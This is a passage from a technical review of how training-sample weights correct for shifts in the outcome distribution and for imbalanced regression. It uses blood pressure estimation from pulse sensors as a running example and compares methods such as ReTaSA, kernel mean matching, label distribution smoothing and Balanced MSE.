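The same thing can happen with blood pressure. Suppose two training patients have readings of 170 and 171 but true pressures of 140 and 165. For the hypertension clinic, their weights are 1.8 and 31. A smooth model has to give the two patients nearly the same prediction, about 152 without weights and 164 with them. A network that fits both patients exactly predicts 140 for one and 165 for the other, whatever the weights. If it joins the two points with a straight line, a new patient with a reading of 170.5 gets a prediction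 of about 152, the same as the smooth model gives without weights.

So a network that fits the noise is still biased, and reweighting the training data can no longer correct the bias. Gogolashvili's proof does not cover such a network because it is about ridge regression, where the penalty keeps the model from fitting the noise, however rich the set of functions it can choose from. The proof by Zhai and colleagues applies only to models that do fit the noise, so the two results do not contradict each other.

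### Early stopping and penalties

Early stopping and penalties on large coefficients can keep a network in the third row of the table, where weights work. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which penalises squared coefficients, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse. In a wide network, if the training error stays below a small number ε, the weighted and unweighted models' predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

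The effect of a given set of weights therefore depends on the penalty and the stopping time. Byrd and Lipton object that the penalty has no obvious connection with the weighting the developer wants, and ask how to choose it. This matters even more under target shift, because a network that responds only partly to correct weights probably behaves like a model trained with flattened weights, which fits a population between the training patients and the clinic's.

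Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how much stronger the weights need to be in one simple case. They keep a trained network fixed except for its last layer, which they retrain with weights on new examples. This layer usually has too few coefficients to fit every example. For two classes and squared error, they derive the weight on the rare class that makes the error rates of the two classes equal. If p is the share of the rare class and δ is the number of coefficients per example, the weight is

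(1 − p)/p + [(1 − p)/p − 1] · δ / (2p − δ).

The first term is the usual ratio of the two classes. When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and the model has one coefficient for every five examples, the usual ratio is 4 but the formula gives 7. As δ approaches 2p, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight makes the error rates equal. In their tests on photographs of faces, the best weight also rose as the number of examples fell. The formula equalizes error rates rather than minimizing error in a deployment population, so it does not carry over to blood pressure. But it suggests that a developer should tune the strength of the weights on held-out patients.

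Discarding examples from the common class is another option. Byrd and Lipton found that this changed the network's predictions even where weighting did not, since a network cannot fit examples that have been removed. But in Stromberg and colleagues' analysis of the last layer, discarding examples gave a higher error for both classes than the best weights did, because it left fewer examples for estimating the same number of coefficients.

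Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution, citing earlier comparisons in which weighting methods did not significantly improve results in real applications even with early stopping. Those comparisons covered many kinds of shift, so they are weaker evidence about target shift with a noisy outcome.

### Where blood pressure networks fit in

The pulse signal leaves blood pressure largely undetermined. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, trained five kinds of network on PulseDB, a large collection of hospital recordings. On people who were not in the training data, the best network had an MAE of 13.9 mmHg for SBP. The SD of SBP is 19 mmHg in one of PulseDB's two source databases and 23 mmHg in the other. If the pressures were normally distributed, predicting the mean for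 everyone would give an MAE of about 15 to 18 mmHg. Patients with similar signals must therefore have quite different pressures, and a narrow or displaced training range will bias the predictions.

Whether weights can correct that bias depends on how closely the network fits its training patients. The training set for this test had about 800,000 ten-second segments from only about 2,200 people, or roughly 360 each. When the people in the test set had also contributed training segments, the MAE fell to 9.0, so the networks do learn something about individual people. Weights would have little effect on a network that identified every training patient and reproduced their pressures.

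The training procedure makes this unlikely. Training lasts at most 50 epochs, and the researchers keep the version of the network that scores best on a separate validation set, a form of early stopping. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same procedure, and some of its networks also estimate how widely pressures vary among people with the same signal.

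A blood pressure network trained like this is therefore probably in the third row of the table. Weights should change its predictions, though perhaps by less than their size suggests, and wrong weights will bias those predictions. A developer can check by comparing the saved version's errors on training and validation patients. If the training error is close to zero, the weights have probably lost most of their effect. The validation score needs weights too, because an unweighted score favours the version that works best for patients like those in the training data, and training may then stop at the wrong point for the clinic.

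## Estimating the weights when deployment outcomes are unknown

To calculate w(y), a developer needs to know how common each blood pressure is in the training data and at the clinic. Usually the developer has cuff measurements for the training patients but only pulse recordings from the clinic. These recordings can be enough under target shift, where patients with the same pressure produce the same spread of readings everywhere. If high readings are then more common at the clinic than in the training data, the clinic must have a larger share of patients with high pressure.

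### From input densities to weights

The density of an input in the deployment population adds up the contributions of all outcomes:

p_dep(x) = ∫ p(x | y) · p_dep(y) dy.

We can replace p_dep(y) with w(y) · p_train(y), and then p(x | y) · p_train(y) with p_train(y | x) · p_train(x). Dividing both sides by p_train(x) gives

p_dep(x) / p_train(x) = ∫ w(y) · p_train(y | x) dy = E_train[w(y) | x].

We can estimate the left side from inputs alone and p_train(y | x) from the labelled training data, so w(y) is the only unknown. Kim and colleagues call this an integral equation because the unknown function is inside an integral.

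In the running example, the readings at the clinic have a mean of 140 mmHg and a variance of 625. In the labelled training data, the differences between readings and true pressures have a mean of 0 and a variance of 225. Since the sensor's error is independent of the pressure, the variances add, so the true pressures at the clinic must have a mean of 140 − 0 = 140 and a variance of 625 − 225 = 400, or an SD of 20. With 1,000 clinic readings, the standard error (the typical sampling error) would be about 0.8 mmHg for the mean and 0.7 for the SD. Errors this small hardly matter, since misjudging the clinic's mean by 10 mmHg added only 0.5 to the RMSE.

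The calculation is easy because we assume that the clinic's pressures follow a normal distribution, so we only have to estimate their mean and variance. If the clinic treated one group of patients with pressures around 125 and another with pressures around 165, we could not detect the gap between the groups from the mean and variance alone. Methods that don't assume a shape for the distribution have to estimate the whole function w(y).

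### Sorting outcomes into bins

When the outcome has only a few possible values, the integral becomes a sum and the problem becomes a small system of linear equations. In the earlier example of a disease and its symptom, 40 of the hospital's 100 patients had both, 5 had the symptom without the disease, 10 had the disease without the symptom, and 45 had neither. At the clinic, 17 of 100 patients have the symptom. The weights must turn the hospital's counts into the clinic's:

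40 · w(disease) + 5 · w(healthy) = 17,

10 · w(disease) + 45 · w(healthy) = 83.

The solution is 0.2 and 1.8, the same weights as before, but this time without anyone at the clinic having been diagnosed.

A classifier's prediction can take the place of the symptom. Let C be the confusion matrix, which records how often each prediction occurs together with each true class in held-out training data, and let q be the share of deployment cases that receive each prediction. The weights w then solve Cw = q. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a form of this as the standard procedure. According to *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026), in 2018 Lipton and colleagues derived the version that solves directly for the weights, and the method stays consistent even if the classifier's probabilities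 are wrong.

An alternative from Saerens and colleagues uses those probabilities. It starts from the training shares, uses Bayes' rule to adjust each new case's probabilities to those shares, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new shares, and repeats. In the symptom example, the estimated share with the disease falls from 50% to 30%, 20%, 16% and 14%, and eventually settles at the correct 10%.

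Both methods were tested on simulated data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the first class made up 10% of the new cases, the repeated adjustment estimated its share at 14.7% and the confusion matrix at 18.1%, both too close to the training share of 50%. Using these estimates still raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with the repeated adjustment and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, compared with 94.0% if the true shares had been used.

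Small errors in the linear system's inputs cause large errors in its solution when the predictions are only weakly related to the outcome. In the example, an error of 2 percentage points in the clinic's symptom share moves the estimated disease share by about 3 points. If the symptom occurred in 50% of diseased and 40% of healthy people, instead of 80% and 10%, the same error would move it by 20 points. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019) penalise weights for their distance from 1 and, in small samples, apply only part of the estimated correction. In their image-classification tests with few unlabelled deployment images, partial correction improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights.

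A developer could divide blood pressure into bins and use the same equations, but the width of the bins matters. In a bin from 150 to 170 mmHg, the training patients average 155 and the clinic's patients 158, so the two groups produce slightly different readings and target shift holds only approximately. Narrower bins reduce this problem but make neighbouring bins harder to tell apart by their readings, as with the weak symptom.

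### Why a continuous outcome needs regularisation

As the bins become narrower, the equations approach the integral equation, which is ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error in the estimated density ratio can cause a huge error in w(y). The running example shows where this instability comes from. When outcomes and readings are jointly normal, w(y) can be written as a sum of polynomials. The degree-1 polynomial is a straight line and mostly shifts the mean, the degree-2 polynomial is a parabola and mostly changes the spread, and higher degrees add finer wiggles.

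Patients with the same reading have different true pressures, so averaging over them shrinks each pattern. The pattern of degree k keeps a fraction s = r^k of its size, where r is the correlation between readings and true pressures, here 0.71. Recovering w(y) requires dividing by s, which also multiplies the error in the estimated density ratio by 1/s.

Regularisation limits this by accepting some bias. The Tikhonov method, which Kim and colleagues use, adds a penalty of α times the average squared distance of the weights from 1. It recovers a fraction s²/(s² + α) of each pattern and multiplies errors by at most 1/(2√α), which is 5 when α is 0.01.

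| Degree of the pattern | Share left in the density ratio | Error multiplied by, without a penalty | Share recovered with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 1.4 | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 96% |
| 5 | 18% | 5.7 | 76% |
| 10 | 3% | 32 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 0.01% |

A more precise sensor makes the problem much easier. With an error SD of 5 mmHg instead of 15, 59% of the degree-10 pattern would remain.

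Losing the fine patterns does little harm to the predictions here. If the weights are otherwise close to 1, an error of typical size 0.1 in the degree-1 pattern changes the best prediction by about 0.75 mmHg, while the same error in the degree-10 pattern changes it by about 0.1 mmHg. The blurring that makes a wiggle in w(y) hard to detect also reduces its effect on the average pressure at a given reading.

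### Matching the inputs

The first two methods for continuous outcomes look for weights that make the training inputs resemble the deployment inputs. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses kernel mean matching. A kernel K scores how similar two inputs are, for example with a bell curve that peaks when they are equal. Multiplying the integral equation by K and averaging over the training inputs gives

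E_train[w(y) · K(x*, x)] = E_dep[K(x*, x)]

for any reference input x*. In other words, a given pulse wave must be as similar, on average, to the weighted training patients as it is to the clinic's patients. This avoids estimating any densities. The method chooses a weight for each training patient so that the two sides agree as closely as possible.

Nguyen and colleagues object that the method has three settings and no reliable way to choose them. The width of the bell curve is the hardest to choose, because changing it also changes the measure of how well the two sides agree, so the scores for different widths cannot be compared. They write w(y) as a sum of bell curves centred on the training outcomes, with no negative coefficients and with weights that average 1. Their method then minimises the squared difference between the deployment input density and the weighted training input density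 (L2 matching), and cross-validation can choose all its settings. The method took about two and a half hours on a toy problem with 300 training cases, compared with one minute for kernel mean matching.

On ten benchmark datasets, regression with L2 matching had a smaller error than unweighted regression on nine and the same error on the tenth. Kernel mean matching had a larger error than unweighted regression on three, and on one of these, "elevators", its error was more than 12 times as large.

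### Solving the equation directly

Kim and colleagues' method, ReTaSA, solves the penalised integral equation directly. It estimates the ratio of input densities and replaces each conditional average with a weighted average over similar training cases. This gives one linear equation per training case, and a computer can solve them all in a single step. Kim and colleagues proved that the estimated weights converge to the true weights as the amount of data grows, and say they were the first to prove this for continuous outcomes.

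Kim and colleagues compared the methods on two real datasets. The first contains the heights and body weights of 1,035 baseball players, and the task was to predict outfielders' heights from their body weights after training on players in other positions. The second contains weather records from Szeged, Hungary, and the task was to predict temperature from humidity in November and December after training on January to October of the same year. For comparison, they also calculated "oracle" weights from the actual deployment outcomes. The table shows how much each method reduced the mean squared error compared with unweighted training.

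| Weights | Baseball | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the actual outcomes | 12.7% | 35.6% |
| ReTaSA | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Kernel mean matching | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| L2 matching | −5.9% | −8.4% |

ReTaSA achieved a little over half of the possible gain on both datasets. The weather results varied widely from year to year, with an SD of 16 percentage points for ReTaSA and 65 for kernel mean matching. L2 matching did worse than using no weights on both datasets, although it never did in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Each team found its own method best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Target shift holds only approximately in these data, since a catcher and an outfielder of the same height may differ in build.

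Most of these experiments test the easier direction of shift, in which deployment outcomes are less spread out than training outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues drew their benchmark test cases from a limited band of outcomes and their training cases from the remaining data, and Kim and colleagues simulated a narrower spread at deployment. These results provide little evidence about a clinic whose patients have a wider range of pressures than the training patients, which is a harder case, as the effective sample sizes showed.

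Estimating the density of a whole pulse recording is infeasible, so Kim and colleagues first train an ordinary model and then use its prediction as the input. This is valid under target shift because, if the recordings of patients at 150 mmHg have the same distribution in training and deployment, the model's predictions for them do too. The training predictions should come from patients the model has not seen. A network predicts more accurately for patients it was trained on than for new patients, and that difference would look like a shift.

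### How much data the weights need

Liu and Guo start from the same identity as kernel mean matching. They write it as

U w = u,

where u is the average of K over the deployment inputs and U is the operator that turns a weight function into the corresponding weighted average over the training cases. Their method estimates U and u from samples and solves for w. Directly inverting the equation would divide each component of the solution by a number t, which may be close to zero. They replace 1/t with a safer function. Ridge regression uses 1/(t + μ), for example, while spectral cutoff keeps 1/t when t is at least μ and discards the component otherwise. Any negative weights then become zero.

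With n labelled training cases and n unlabelled deployment inputs, the error in the estimated weight function is at most a constant times

n^(−ι/(2ι+2)),

apart from a factor for the level of confidence. The number ι measures how smooth w(y) is, counting as smooth only those patterns that leave a strong trace in the inputs. If ι = 1, the exponent is −1/4, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. If ι = ½, it takes 64 times as much. No method can improve on this rate without further assumptions. The error here is a strict measure that penalises wiggles as well as size. Liu and Guo could not derive a rate for the ordinary average squared error, because two outcomes that produce nearly the same inputs are hard to tell apart however common they are.

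The final regression, as noted earlier, improves as fast as it would without any shift if the set of cases for estimating the weights is large enough. With n_w cases in that set and n_f in the regression set, the condition is

n_w^(2ι/(2ι+2)) ≥ n_f.

The earlier figures of a million cases for the weights and 1,000 for the regression assume ι = 1, the greatest smoothness that ridge regression can exploit. Spectral cutoff can exploit smoother weight functions, and with ι = 3 it needs about 10,000 cases for the weights. In the running example, a developer willing to assume normal distributions could estimate the weights well from 1,000 labelled patients and 1,000 unlabelled readings.

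### When the inputs cannot reveal the weights

More data helps only if the equation has a single solution, in which case the weights are called identifiable. According to Kim and colleagues, this holds exactly when the zero function is the only function of y whose training average is zero at every input. If some other function h(y) had this property, w(y) and w(y) + h(y) would fit the inputs equally well.

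If the sensor saturates, so that everyone above 160 mmHg produces the same spread of readings, the readings can show how many of the clinic's patients are above 160 but not whether they are mostly at 165 or at 190. Similarly, a yes-or-no symptom supplies too few equations to identify the weights for three grades of a disease. In the extreme case, a sensor with no usable signal gives the same spread of readings at every clinic, so its readings contain no information about the patients there. The change of population also does the most damage in this case, so the weights are hardest to estimate when they are most needed.

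Regularised methods return an answer even when the weights are not identifiable. Liu and Guo's estimate approaches the solution with the smallest norm, which is roughly the one containing only features that can be inferred from the inputs. Under their smoothness condition, this solution is the true weight function. That assumption may be reasonable, but the data cannot confirm it.

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe a way to estimate an average over the deployment population, such as the mean pressure at the clinic, without knowing the weights. The developer guesses w(y), and the estimate converges on the right answer even if the guess is wrong, though a bad guess makes it noisier. Lee, Ma and Zhao then use the method to improve the guess, since the density of outcomes near 150 mmHg is itself an average over the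 population.

### When the sensor changes too

All of these methods attribute every difference between the two sets of inputs to the patients' blood pressure. This is wrong if the clinic uses another sensor or fits it differently, because p(x | y) then changes. The table shows the effect in the running example, given unlimited data, for two developers. One estimates the clinic's blood pressure distribution by subtracting 225 from the variance of its readings, and the other knows the true distribution from a survey.

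| Sensor at the clinic | RMSE, no weights | RMSE, weights from readings | RMSE, weights from a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 16.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Reads 10 mmHg too high | 13.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Reads 10 mmHg too low | 19.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Error SD of 20 instead of 15 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 14.7 |

When the sensor reads 10 mmHg too high, the first developer concludes that the clinic's mean pressure is 150, and the predictions are 10 too high on average. Using the survey limits the error to 6.4, because the model shrinks part of the offset away. The unweighted model does slightly better still, but only because its predictions would otherwise be too low and the offset happens to cancel half of that error. When the sensor reads too low, the unweighted model's two errors add up.

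Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show that, for classifiers, a change in p(x | y) adds up to 2(1 + λ) times its size to the error bound, where λ is the fraction of the correction applied. Applying the full correction therefore doubles this term compared with using no weights. They expect their method to perform reasonably when the change is slight.

Other methods try to estimate the changes in p(y) and p(x | y) together. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* allows p(x | y) to change in restricted ways and transforms the training inputs to match. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* looks for features of the input whose distribution for a given outcome stays the same. The restrictions are essential because unlabelled readings alone, however many there are, cannot separate the two changes. For example, if the new sensor's offset is unknown, a mean reading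 of 150 could come from a mean pressure of 150 with no offset, or from a mean pressure of 140 with an offset of 10.

### What a developer can check

A developer can test some consequences of target shift without deployment outcomes. Under target shift, the clinic's readings cannot vary less than the sensor's error, so a variance below 225 would rule target shift out. A symptom rate of 90% at the clinic would also rule it out, since only 80% of people with the disease have the symptom. With several input features, the developer can estimate the weights from one feature and check whether the weighted training patients also match the clinic's patients on the others. If they match on the timing of the pulse wave but not on its shape, p(x | y) has probably changed.

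Passing these checks is weak evidence. With a single reading, an offset always passes, because a different mean pressure explains it perfectly. Saerens and colleagues propose a test for whether the class shares have changed. In their simulation, it was significant in all ten runs whenever the shares differed and in none when they did not. But the test assumes that p(x | y) is constant, so a new sensor could also make it significant.

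Measuring some outcomes at the clinic is often the better option. But if the sensor is unchanged, 1,000 readings determine the clinic's mean pressure about as precisely as 640 cuff measurements, and its SD about as precisely as 410, so readings are a good substitute when they cost almost nothing. Existing records may be even cheaper, but they can mislead if doctors mostly measured the patients they were worried about.

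Cuff measurements are more useful when the same patients also wear the sensor, because the developer can then use the paired readings and pressures to check p(x | y) directly. With 50 such patients, the standard error of the sensor's offset would be about 2 mmHg, so an offset of 10 mmHg would be obvious, and the developer could subtract it from every reading before estimating the weights.

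## Weighting every outcome value equally

Many developers can't estimate weights for a particular clinic because they don't know where people will use their model, or they want it to be accurate even at rare pressures. They weight the training patients as if every pressure in the range were equally common, which is called flat weighting.

Research on this goal goes by the name of imbalanced regression. Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, defined the version for neural networks: learn from a skewed distribution of outcomes, possibly with gaps, then predict well on a test set balanced over the whole range. They mention blood pressure as one such outcome. In the importance weight, a constant takes the place of p_dep(y):

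w(y) ∝ 1 / p_train(y).

The method is the same as before, but the developer now uses the weights to decide how much the errors for different patients should count. The clinic's distribution was something the developer could estimate correctly or incorrectly, whereas the flat distribution is a choice, since no hospital has as many patients at 190 mmHg as at 120.

### Flat weighting in the running example

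If all pressures are equally common, Bayes' rule reduces to p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y). The sensor's error is normal with an SD of 15 mmHg, so when the reading is 170, the distribution of possible true pressures is centred on 170, and the best prediction is the reading itself. Predictions no longer shrink toward the training mean, and the RMSE is 15 mmHg at every pressure.

The table compares this rule with the two earlier ones in three populations. The flat population has equal numbers of patients at every pressure from 80 to 200.

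| Rule | RMSE, training population | RMSE, clinic | RMSE, flat population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training population | 10.6 | 16.0 | 21.4 |
| Best for the clinic | 13.2 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| Raw reading | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Each rule is more accurate on average in the population it was made for. At the clinic, the raw reading is more accurate than the clinic's own rule only for the 11% of patients whose true pressure is below 108 or above 172. Weighting every value equally also leaves some shrinkage near the ends of any finite range. If nobody has a pressure above 200, the best prediction for a reading of 200 is 188.

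### How steep to make the weights

In the training population, a pressure of 170 is 259 times as rare as one of 120, so inverse-frequency weights make a patient at 170 count 259 times as much as a patient at 120. Weighting all pressures from 80 to 200 this way would reduce the effective sample size to about 0.01% of the training set. Most methods therefore use less extreme weights.

Yang and colleagues tested weights of 1/p_train(y) and the square root of 1/p_train(y). The square-root weights make the training distribution proportional to √p_train(y), which here is a normal distribution with the same mean of 120 and an SD of 21.2. The model then behaves as if it had trained on that wider population.

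They also proposed label distribution smoothing, after an experiment with two image datasets trimmed to have identical distributions of labels. One had 100 unrelated categories and the other had ages from 0 to 99. The network's error on a category depended strongly on how many examples that category had (a correlation of −0.76), but the link was weaker for ages (−0.47), presumably because a network learns about 41-year-olds from pictures of people aged 40 and 42. The method therefore spreads each count over neighbouring outcomes with a bell-shaped kernel k,

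p̃(y′) = ∫ k(y, y′) · p_train(y) dy,

and uses 1/p̃(y′) as the weight. The smoothed density correlated with the error on ages at −0.83. Its inverse still grows without limit where data are very sparse. According to *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025), Yang and colleagues deal with this by clipping the density separately for each dataset.

DenseWeight, another method from 2021, avoids the division. It estimates the density of outcomes, rescales it to p′(y), which is 0 at the rarest training outcome and 1 at the commonest, and sets

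w(y) ∝ max(1 − α · p′(y), ε),

where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents zero or negative weights. The developer chooses α. At 0 all patients count equally, and at 1 the commonest outcome counts for almost nothing.

The table applies these formulas to the running example, assuming unlimited data.

| Weights | Weight at 170 relative to 120 | Prediction for a reading of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 145 |
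| DenseWeight, α = 0.9 | 10 | 148 |
| Square-root inverse | 16 | 153 |
| Matched to the clinic | 138 | 159 |
| Inverse of the density smoothed with an SD of 5 mmHg | 148 | 165 |
| Inverse | 259 | 170 |

Only the weighting in the last row removes the shrinkage. The others fit the model to a population between the training patients and one where every outcome value is equally common, which can work better for the clinic. Square-root weights give an RMSE of 13.7 there, compared with 15.0 for inverse weights and 16.0 for no weights.

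Moukpe, Chan and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications*, tune the steepness of the weights. One of their families of weights is 1/p^α, and they report that values of α above 1 help on some datasets. In the running example, these weights give a shrinkage factor of 1/(2 − α), so values of α above 1 would overshoot. At α = 1.5 the factor is 2, and a reading of 170 would lead to a prediction of 220 if the range allowed it.

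### Making up rare examples

Instead of raising the weight of rare cases, a developer can invent more of them. SMOTER, an early method, picks two similar cases with rare outcomes and creates a new one between them:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The new case gets an outcome between those of the two originals. *SMOGN* (Branco, Torgo and Ribeiro, 2017) combines this interpolation with a second technique, which copies a rare case and adds a little normally distributed noise. It interpolates when the two cases are close together and adds noise when they are not. It also discards some common cases. Branco and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the model, and that random forests were among those that gained most.

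Both methods must first decide which outcomes are rare. *Local Distribution-Based Adaptive Oversampling for Imbalanced Regression* calls the cut-offs that such methods use arbitrary, because outcomes form a continuum. For pulse signals, a larger problem is that interpolation may produce inputs that no human body would generate. If two patients' waves peak at different moments, their average can have two low peaks. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection for images and physiological signals.

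*More Data or Better Algorithms* (Alahyari, 2025) presents LatentDiff, which generates new internal features for rare outcomes instead of interpolating raw inputs. It first trains a network, then trains a generative model on the network's internal features and uses it to produce the new ones. It discards any that lie too far from the real features for that outcome. But the generative model is trained on the same few rare cases, so it has no information about how a patient at 190 would differ from them.

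### Changing the loss instead of the weights

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, keep every training example at equal weight and build the training distribution into the loss. The network's output f(x) stands for the centre of a normal distribution of outcomes, with SD σ, that people with input x would have in a flat population. Multiplying that distribution by p_train(y) and rescaling it gives the distribution they should have in the training population. Training then looks for the f that makes the recorded outcomes most likely. For a fixed σ, this amounts to minimising

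(y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + log ∫ N(y′; f(x), σ²) · p_train(y′) dy′,

where N is the normal density. The integral is large when f(x) lies among common outcomes, so the loss penalises predictions there and pushes them outward. If p_train is flat, the integral is constant and ordinary squared error remains.

In the running example σ is 15, and apart from a constant the loss becomes

(y − f)² / 450 − (f − 120)² / 900.

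The expected value of this loss is smallest at f = 2 · E_train[y | x] − 120. For a reading of 170, the training conditional mean is 145, so the prediction is 2 · 145 − 120 = 170, the same as perfect inverse weights would give with unlimited data. But this loss doesn't count any patient 259 times, so a few patients cannot dominate the training steps.

The method depends instead on σ, the assumed sensor error. If the developer assumed an error of 10 mmHg, the prediction would be 156, and at 20 mmHg it would be 189. Ren and colleagues let the network learn σ during training, which worked almost as well as using the true value in most of their simulations. The formula also assumes that deviations are normal with the same spread for everyone, which would be false if the sensor fitted some patients poorly. In this example the loss only stretches the conditional mean, so the developer could get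 the same result by stretching the predictions after training.

Ren and colleagues evaluate the integral by approximating p_train with a mixture of normal distributions, with bins, or with the outcomes in the current minibatch. The minibatch version in effect trains the network to pick out which of the batch's outcomes belongs to a given input.

### The founding results

In the standard tests, a model estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. Yang and colleagues built one test with 191,500 training images, between 1 and 7,149 for each year of age, and a smaller one called AgeDB with 12,200. They called ages with more than 100 training images "many-shot" and those with fewer than 20 "few-shot", and put the rest in a medium group. The table shows mean absolute errors in years on test sets that they designed to be balanced.

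| Method | Larger set: all | Larger set: common ages | Larger set: rare ages | AgeDB: all | AgeDB: common ages | AgeDB: rare ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.06 | 7.23 | 26.33 | 7.77 | 6.62 | 13.67 |
| SMOGN | 8.03 | 7.30 | 25.93 | 8.26 | 7.64 | 12.09 |
| Square-root inverse weights | 7.87 | 7.24 | 22.76 | 7.81 | 7.16 | 11.20 |
| The same with smoothing of labels and features | 7.78 | 7.20 | 22.19 | 7.55 | 7.01 | 10.79 |
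| Balanced MSE | 8.12 | 7.58 | 23.05 | – | – | – |

Feature smoothing, a companion technique, lets neighbouring ages share statistics inside the network. Square-root weights with both kinds of smoothing cut the error at rare ages by 16% in the larger set and 21% in AgeDB. Most of that came from the weights, since adding the smoothing reduced the error by only 3% to 4%. Even then, predictions for rare ages in the larger set were off by 22 years on average.

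The "all" columns make the corrections look better than they should, because they give rare ages far more weight than real photographs would. In a population like AgeDB's training data, the result for common ages would dominate the average, and on those ages the best weighted model was 6% worse than no correction.

Ren and colleagues found that the larger set's test images were not fully balanced either, so they averaged the error within equal-width age groups and then across groups. On that measure, Balanced MSE reduced the error from 13.9 to 12.7 years, while the best earlier method reduced it to 13.1.

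Their simulations gave stronger evidence against weighting. They drew 1,024 training outcomes from a skewed distribution and generated noisy inputs from them. On the most concentrated normal distribution, the mean squared error was 5.5 without correction and 1.4 with exact inverse weights. Balanced MSE stayed accurate at every level of skew. But their test inputs contained no noise, as if the training patients wore a noisy blood-pressure sensor and the test patients wore a perfect one, whose raw reading has no error. The test therefore measures how well a method recovers the slope of 1, but not how much that slope increases the error for patients with common pressures.

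### Scoring by outcome region

Equal-width groups are now a common way to score these methods. With K bins and n_k test cases in bin k, the balanced mean absolute error is

bMAE = (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_{i in bin k} |y_i − f(x_i)|.

Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, argue for bMAE over separate scores for many-, medium- and few-shot groups. The thresholds that define these groups, 20 and 100 training examples per bin, come from classification, and some datasets have no bins in one of the groups. Three separate scores also leave open whether a gain on rare values justifies a loss on common ones. Using bMAE answers this by treating every bin as equally important, which is itself a value judgement.

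They note that of fifteen papers proposing methods for the problem, fourteen tested on images and only three on time series. Their new suite has nine tasks, including heart rate, in which a model estimates a physical quantity from other sensors. They trained the same network ten times on each task, from different random starting points. For PM10, an air pollutant, the ordinary error was 55 and the balanced error 242, so the usual average largely hid the failures on badly polluted days. For heart rate, the two errors were 4.1 and 5.2 beats per minute.

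Grouping people by their true outcome penalises even the best possible predictor, so a gap of this kind doesn't prove that a model has a fixable fault. In the running example, for 1,000 test patients from the training population with pressures from about 71 to 169, the conditional mean has an MAE of 8.5 and a bMAE of about 13.3. No rule has a lower RMSE for these patients, but the raw reading has a lower bMAE, with 12.0 for both MAE and bMAE. A balanced score should therefore be reported with an ordinary one.

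Puetz and colleagues then tried six corrections and divided each bMAE by that of a model that always predicts the training median. The geometric mean of this ratio across tasks was 0.216 without correction. UVote, which trains several predictors and uses their estimated uncertainty to choose among them, reduced it to 0.173. Label distribution smoothing gave 0.200 and square-root weights gave 0.208, but the uncertainty ranges of both overlap with that of the uncorrected score. Two methods that reshape the network's internal features did worse than no correction, at 0.234 and 0.331.

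Results were also least stable for rare values. In every task, the uncorrected network's error tended to vary more between its ten runs in bins with fewer cases (the rank correlation between bin size and this variation ranged from −0.57 to −0.95). The best corrections did not remove this pattern, so a gain on rare values reported from a single run may be due to chance.

### Gains on rare values, losses on common ones

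Most papers on newer methods report the same trade-off between rare and common outcomes. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict both an outcome and its own uncertainty, and gives extra weight to cases that are both rare and uncertain. On AgeDB, averaged over five runs, the error at rare ages fell from 13.4 to 9.9 years while the error at common ages rose from 6.7 to 7.0. Results for older methods varied widely between datasets. Balanced MSE had the lowest rare-age error on AgeDB, at 9.7, but on a set of protein variants its error was barely lower than with no correction (7.28 against 7.37), while label distribution smoothing reached 4.36.

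Alahyari reports an exception. On the larger age dataset, LatentDiff cut the error at rare ages from 18.2 to 9.8 years and the error at common ages from 7.4 to 7.2. On a sentence-similarity test, however, the error for moderately rare scores rose by 20%. His uncorrected network had an error of 18.2 years at rare ages, while Yang and colleagues' had an error of 26.3 on the same benchmark, so it isn't safe to compare figures from different papers.

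The size of the trade-off seems to depend on the signal in the data. Moukpe and colleagues studied tabular datasets in which the most common bin has at least 1,000 times as many cases as the rarest. They compared DenseLoss, which applies DenseWeight to a network's loss, with their own method, CISIR. CISIR also rewards predictions that correlate with the true values and puts rare cases in every minibatch.

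| Outcome | All cases: DenseLoss | All cases: CISIR | Rare cases: DenseLoss | Rare cases: CISIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in solar proton intensity | 0.071 | 0.184 | 0.626 | 0.441 |
| Peak solar proton intensity | 0.237 | 0.335 | 2.245 | 1.875 |
| Comments on a blog post | 0.169 | 0.280 | 0.747 | 0.709 |
| Torque in a robot arm | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.069 |

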